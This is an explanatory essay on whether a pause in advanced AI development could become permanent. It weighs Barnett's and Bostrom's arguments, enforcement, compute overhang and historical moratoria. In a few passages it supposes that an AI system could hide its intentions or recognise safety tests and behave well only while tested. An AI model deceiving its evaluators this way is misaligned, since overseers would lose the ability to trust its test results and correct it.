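He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 per cent. By an indefinite pause he meant legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market. He defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. The estimate includes all three routes, so it is not the chance that a temporary pause would become indefinite. Someone could accept a figure of 30 per cent and still expect a six-month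 pause to end on time, if they thought most of the risk came from outright bans.

Barnett's examples give the second route little support. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power long before its 2011 moratorium, and most cloning bans did not begin as moratoria. The Swiss moratorium on GM crops, which parliament has extended five times, would have been a better example.

Barnett expected extensions mainly because nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. A system that hides its intentions might pass every inspection. He doubted that companies could provide such proof within decades, or perhaps centuries, without a breakthrough in understanding what happens inside AI models. But governments need not demand proof. Regulators license reactors that could still have accidents, and the scientists at Asilomar resumed their work without knowing the risks. Barnett's argument is strongest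 if governments set a standard for AI that they have not set for other dangerous technologies.

Barnett also expected other groups to take over a pause for their own purposes, such as people who feared losing their jobs or wanted to preserve the status quo. The Swiss case supports him, since parliament kept extending the GM moratorium for commercial and political reasons after research had found little danger. According to *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026), critics worried that a slowdown could strengthen the leading AI companies just as smaller ones were trying to catch up. The leading companies would have little reason to want a permanent halt, because they need better models to sell, but they might welcome permanent rules that only they could afford to follow.

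Finally, governments might fear what would happen when the pause ended. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy in graphics processors, the chips most used to train AI, doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a ten-year pause in training would end with 16 times as much computing power per dollar, and a twenty-year pause with 256 times as much. Companies could use this build-up, called a compute overhang, all at once. Barnett thought governments might foresee the sudden jump and extend the pause, which would make the eventual jump larger.

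### Bostrom's lasting ban

The philosopher Nick Bostrom once argued that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. That calculation counted everyone who might ever live. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counts only people alive today and finds that much shorter delays are usually best.

His basic model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful launch of superintelligence would end ageing and raise this to 1,400 years, while a failed launch would kill everyone. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. If the risk starts at p and falls at a steady rate r, a launch after t years gives a person an expected

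40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − p × e^(−rt))

years of life. The first part counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the 1,400 years by the chance of living to see the launch and the chance that it succeeds. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives these results:

| Launch date | Expected years of life, 20% initial risk | Expected years of life, 50% initial risk |
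|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,120 | 700 |
| Best date | 1,121 (after 8 months) | 910 (after 9.4 years) |
| After 50 years | 429 | 429 |
| Never | 40 | 40 |

In both cases, a fifty-year pause gives people less than half the years that the best pause would. The comparison depends heavily on the promise of 1,400 years and on leaving out future generations, for whom a fifty-year delay would matter little. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom does not ask whether people would consent to the gamble.

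Bostrom warns that a pause sold as a brief chance for safety work to catch up could harden into a "de facto permaban". He thinks the danger depends on who does the pausing:

- **A leading company uses up its lead.** This kind is the least likely to last too long, because it ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small example.
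- **A government imposes a moratorium.** This can last longer. Bostrom sees less danger if officials act for practical reasons than if a mass movement makes the very idea of superintelligence shameful.
- **Countries agree on a prohibition.** This has the greatest risk of becoming permanent, since under tight enforcement AI development could not continue anywhere.

Weaker enforcement would make a permanent ban less likely but leave AI development to the least cooperative states. Bostrom suggests that a limited agreement might partly avoid both dangers. For example, the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a set period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

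### How a launch can be postponed every year

Bostrom describes one way a pause could continue even though nobody wants it to be permanent. People often care much more about the present than about any later time, so they could keep postponing the end of the pause, like a swimmer who means to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water.

Suppose that launching superintelligence causes 6 units of harm immediately, through risk and disruption, and brings 10 units of benefit a year later. The decision-makers give everything after the present half as much weight as the present.

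| Choice | Value as judged today |
|---|---|
| Launch today | −6 + ½ × 10 = −1 |
| Launch next year | ½ × (−6 + 10) = +2 |
| Never launch | 0 |

They sincerely plan to launch next year. When next year comes, the cost of 6 is immediate again, so launching is worth −1 and they postpone again. They never launch, although they prefer launching next year to never launching.

A steady discount would not cause this. If each year counted for half as much as the year before, launching today would still be worth −1, but launching next year would be worth −0.5. The decision-makers would choose never to launch, and they would not change their minds later.

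Competition can end repeated postponement. Suppose a rival is certain to launch within a year if the leader waits, and coming second would mean a loss of L for the leader. Because the leader gives future outcomes half weight, waiting is worth −L/2. Launching today is worth −1, so the leader launches today if L is greater than 2. If the rival has only an even chance of launching, waiting is worth 1 − L/4, and L must be greater than 8. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

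A binding law could also break the cycle. Today's decision-makers value a launch next year at +2, so they would vote now for a law requiring it. But a later legislature can usually amend such a law, as the Swiss parliament did whenever the GM moratorium was due to lapse.

The same result is possible even if nobody's preferences are inconsistent. Leaders who are neither old nor sick may have good reason to wait for decades, and by then a new generation of healthy leaders may have the same reason.

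### Ending a pause on evidence

Many supporters of a pause want it to last until AI is safe enough, rather than until a fixed date. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that humanity could lift a halt once it had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Some systems, such as narrow tools for biology and medicine, would remain legal throughout, and governments would allow more as they understood AI better.

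Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, do not want it to last forever. They write that researchers or a rogue developer would eventually get around a monitoring regime (*Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They hope to use the time a ban provides to raise human intelligence through biotechnology until researchers can build superintelligence safely on the first attempt.

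Bostrom's own work partly supports ending a pause based on evidence. When he adds safety tests to his model, the best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they do not, rather than to fix a date in advance. In this model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10 per cent risk has a 59 per cent chance of passing five tests, and one with a 20 per cent risk has a 33 per cent chance. At 80 per cent risk, the chance is only 0.03 per cent. Such tests would quickly expose a very dangerous system but could not reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk.

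Strong evidence that AI development can safely resume would be hard to get. A system would have to pass about 300 tests in a row to rule out a risk above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and it might still be dangerous if it recognised the tests. Barnett can therefore reply that a pause is permanent in practice if nobody can meet the condition for ending it. "Justified confidence" is an especially vague condition because it does not specify an acceptable risk.

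Supporters of a pause can answer that it should continue if nobody can show that the risk is low. The two sides then disagree mainly about who should bear the burden of proof, and less about whether a pause would last. Governments could make the condition for ending a pause more practical by setting a maximum acceptable risk and naming a body to judge whether it is met. They could also lift restrictions in stages, as the US National Institutes of Health did with recombinant DNA.

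Barnett's argument persuaded some supporters of restraint. David Manheim, who favoured a pause until regulators were ready, was mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a review of the 2023 debate. But he doubted that governments would keep a policy indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant.

### Whether long restraint needs a police state

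Barnett thought that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He expected developers would eventually need only about 10^24 calculations to train human-level AI, an amount of computing that cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban on chip production made computing ten times as expensive, a decade of technical progress could cancel the increase. He pointed out that governments cannot even eliminate tax havens, and a country that broke an AI pause could gain far more than a tax haven does.

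People still raise this objection. In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training frontier AI. The neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

AI Impacts' "muddling along" essay argues that ordinary institutions can hold back a technology for decades. The United States built so few reactors between 1978 and 2023 that a person who knew this in 1978 might have predicted a war or a dictatorship, but neither happened and other industries kept growing. The essay also argues that innovation depends on a few places with unusual concentrations of skill and money, so research that stops in one country often does not move to another.

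Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made a similar point about housing. He thought people a century ago would have said that California could not effectively ban new houses without a very competent police state. Barnett replied that zoning did expand government power, as its opponents in the 1920s had feared. He added that a housing ban can work in one state, but an AI ban fails if developers can train the same system in Switzerland.

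Barnett has the stronger argument here, because houses in Nevada do not undermine a Californian ban. The nuclear example is also weaker than it looks, since US utilities had largely lost interest in new reactors and the government did not need to stop them. But the essay is right that enforcing a ban does not require watching everyone if the technology depends on rare equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) attributes the feasibility of monitoring AI chips largely to their complex and centralised manufacture.

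How long this advantage would last depends on how fast training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Barnett, who is not the author of the 2023 essay, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, a threefold yearly improvement would reduce this to one chip in about ten and a half years, and a sixtyfold improvement would do so in less than three.

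The "muddling along" essay predicts that improvements would slow sharply during a long pause, as money and talent move elsewhere. Governments could also restrict the research directly. Peter Barnett suggests tracking the relatively few people who can advance frontier AI and interviewing them regularly. This would intrude on those researchers but would not require surveillance of the whole population. It would work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

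The essay's evidence mostly concerns stops of about 50 years, and its author accepts that there is much less evidence for a 1,000-year pause. According to the essay, Matthew Barnett agrees that existing institutions might be able to maintain a 50-year pause. The police-state argument is therefore more convincing against a pause lasting centuries than against one lasting decades.

### Whether competition would end a pause early

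A pause that is hard to enforce may collapse long before it could become permanent. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that most participants in the 2023 debate expected any pause to be temporary. When he tried severe limits on computing power in a forecasting model, its date for transformative AI moved only from 2040 to 2070.

Rivalry between states could end a pause much sooner. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* questions whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was complying, or whether Beijing would stop while American companies were ahead. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that an AI slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear arms treaties. The Soviet Union broke the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests partly because it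 did not want to freeze an American lead.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used game theory to examine when such a pause would hold. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. There are four possible situations:

- Both states fear catastrophe so much that each would pause whatever the other did.
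- Both would pause if they trusted each other, but each would race if it expected the other to.
- The leader pauses, but the state behind races to overtake it.
- Both race, because they fear defeat more than catastrophe.

A mutual pause is stable in the first two situations, though in the second its stability depends on trust. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause becomes more attractive as the expected cost of catastrophe rises or the winner's advantage shrinks. States that are nearly level are the most tempted to race. The model covers when rivals would keep to a pause, but not how they would agree to end one.

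The conditions that keep a pause from collapsing could also make it last too long. If both states prefer to pause whatever the other does, neither has to fear that its rival will launch first, so competition would not break Bostrom's cycle of postponement. The argument that competition would keep a pause from becoming permanent therefore works only for pauses that are weak or leave out an important developer.

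An early collapse also carries risks. If the United States paused and China caught up, American companies might rush to resume, using the computing power they had built up but without the safety work that was supposed to justify the pause.

### Evidence for a compute overhang

Other technologies offer little evidence of a sudden jump after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs, from a database with 135 entries and 21 case studies of technological progress. The researcher looked for technologies that had progressed steadily, paused for an outside reason, and then grown rapidly back to the old trend because an important input had kept improving.

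The land speed record was the closest match. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose extremely fast for two years, but it did not quite reach the level predicted by the earlier trend.

Optical cables fitted the expected curve better, but their pause was technical, because engineers needed three simultaneous improvements to produce the next generation. Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, was a true ban that was then fully reversed. Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. This is weak evidence, because the researcher could not find comparable prices and the ban may have changed people's drinking habits.

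AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Investors and skilled workers leave a banned industry, and demand for its inputs falls, so the inputs improve more slowly. These effects would be weaker in a pause that lets companies keep running their existing models, because the companies would still need chips. A six-month pause would also give few researchers a reason to change careers.

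Another suggested reason a pause could become permanent is that governments seldom lift bans completely. The coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry has become poorer. This supports Matthew Barnett's fear of extensions, though the search weakens his fear of a sudden jump. However, one of the examples given is the 1974 recombinant DNA pause, which is wrongly described as a ban on all such experiments.

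The search is evidence against an overhang but does not rule one out for AI, because developers can turn extra computing power into better models more directly than is usual in other technologies. Governments could reduce the danger by lifting a pause gradually. After a ten-year pause with a 16-fold overhang, they could let the largest permitted training run double every six months. If chips kept improving at the same rate as during the pause, the limit would catch up with the available computing power in two and a half years.

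### AI compared with earlier technologies

AI has features in common with both the pauses that collapsed and the ones that lasted.

| Technology | Demand | Developers | Cost of entry | Checking a stop | Measuring safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Strong, from governments | Eight states | Very high | Easy, except for small underground tests | Fallout is measurable |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Strong among scientists | A small field | Low | Hard | Tests of bacteria in the laboratory |
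| US nuclear power after 1974 | Weak | Dozens of utilities | Very high | Easy | Operating and accident records |
| Reproductive cloning | Very weak | Almost none | Moderate | Hard before a birth | Animal experiments |
| GM crops in Europe | Weak | A few large companies | High | Easy for added genes, hard for small edits | Feeding studies and field trials |
| Gain-of-function research | Limited to specialists | A few laboratories | Moderate | Hard | Mainly comparisons with natural viruses |
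| Heritable genome editing | Small but growing | A few start-ups | Moderate | Hard before a birth | Embryo tests that can miss errors |
| Frontier AI | Very strong | A few companies, mainly American and Chinese | Very high but falling | Feasible for large training runs, hard for research | No agreed test |

The clearest difference between AI and human cloning is demand. Hardly anyone wants to clone a person, whereas companies, armed forces and ordinary users all want better AI, which makes a permanent pause less likely. But most serious proposals would leave existing models in use, which would satisfy some of the demand and weaken the pressure to resume development. Simulations and laboratory experiments similarly weakened the pressure to end the US pause in nuclear tests by meeting some of the need for them.

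The small number of frontier developers makes an AI pause easier to start, just as the small number of nuclear powers made it easier to pause nuclear tests in 1958. But the cost of entry may not keep the number of developers small for long. A nuclear weapons programme still takes a state's resources, while better training methods could eventually let small groups train dangerous AI. A long pause would then become harder to enforce each year, unless governments also slowed research into those methods.

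A pause is easier to verify before a dangerous model has been trained than after. Inspectors can count the chips in a large training run, but a finished model can run on a few. The weights of leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a developer has no known way to prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. Peter Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare before anyone trains a dangerous model, and warns that they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it.

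Safety is harder to measure for AI than for most of the earlier technologies. An AI system that behaves well in a test may be safe, or it may have detected the test, something a laboratory bacterium cannot do. Until researchers can distinguish the two cases, those who want to end a pause will struggle to produce a result that convinces those who want to continue it.
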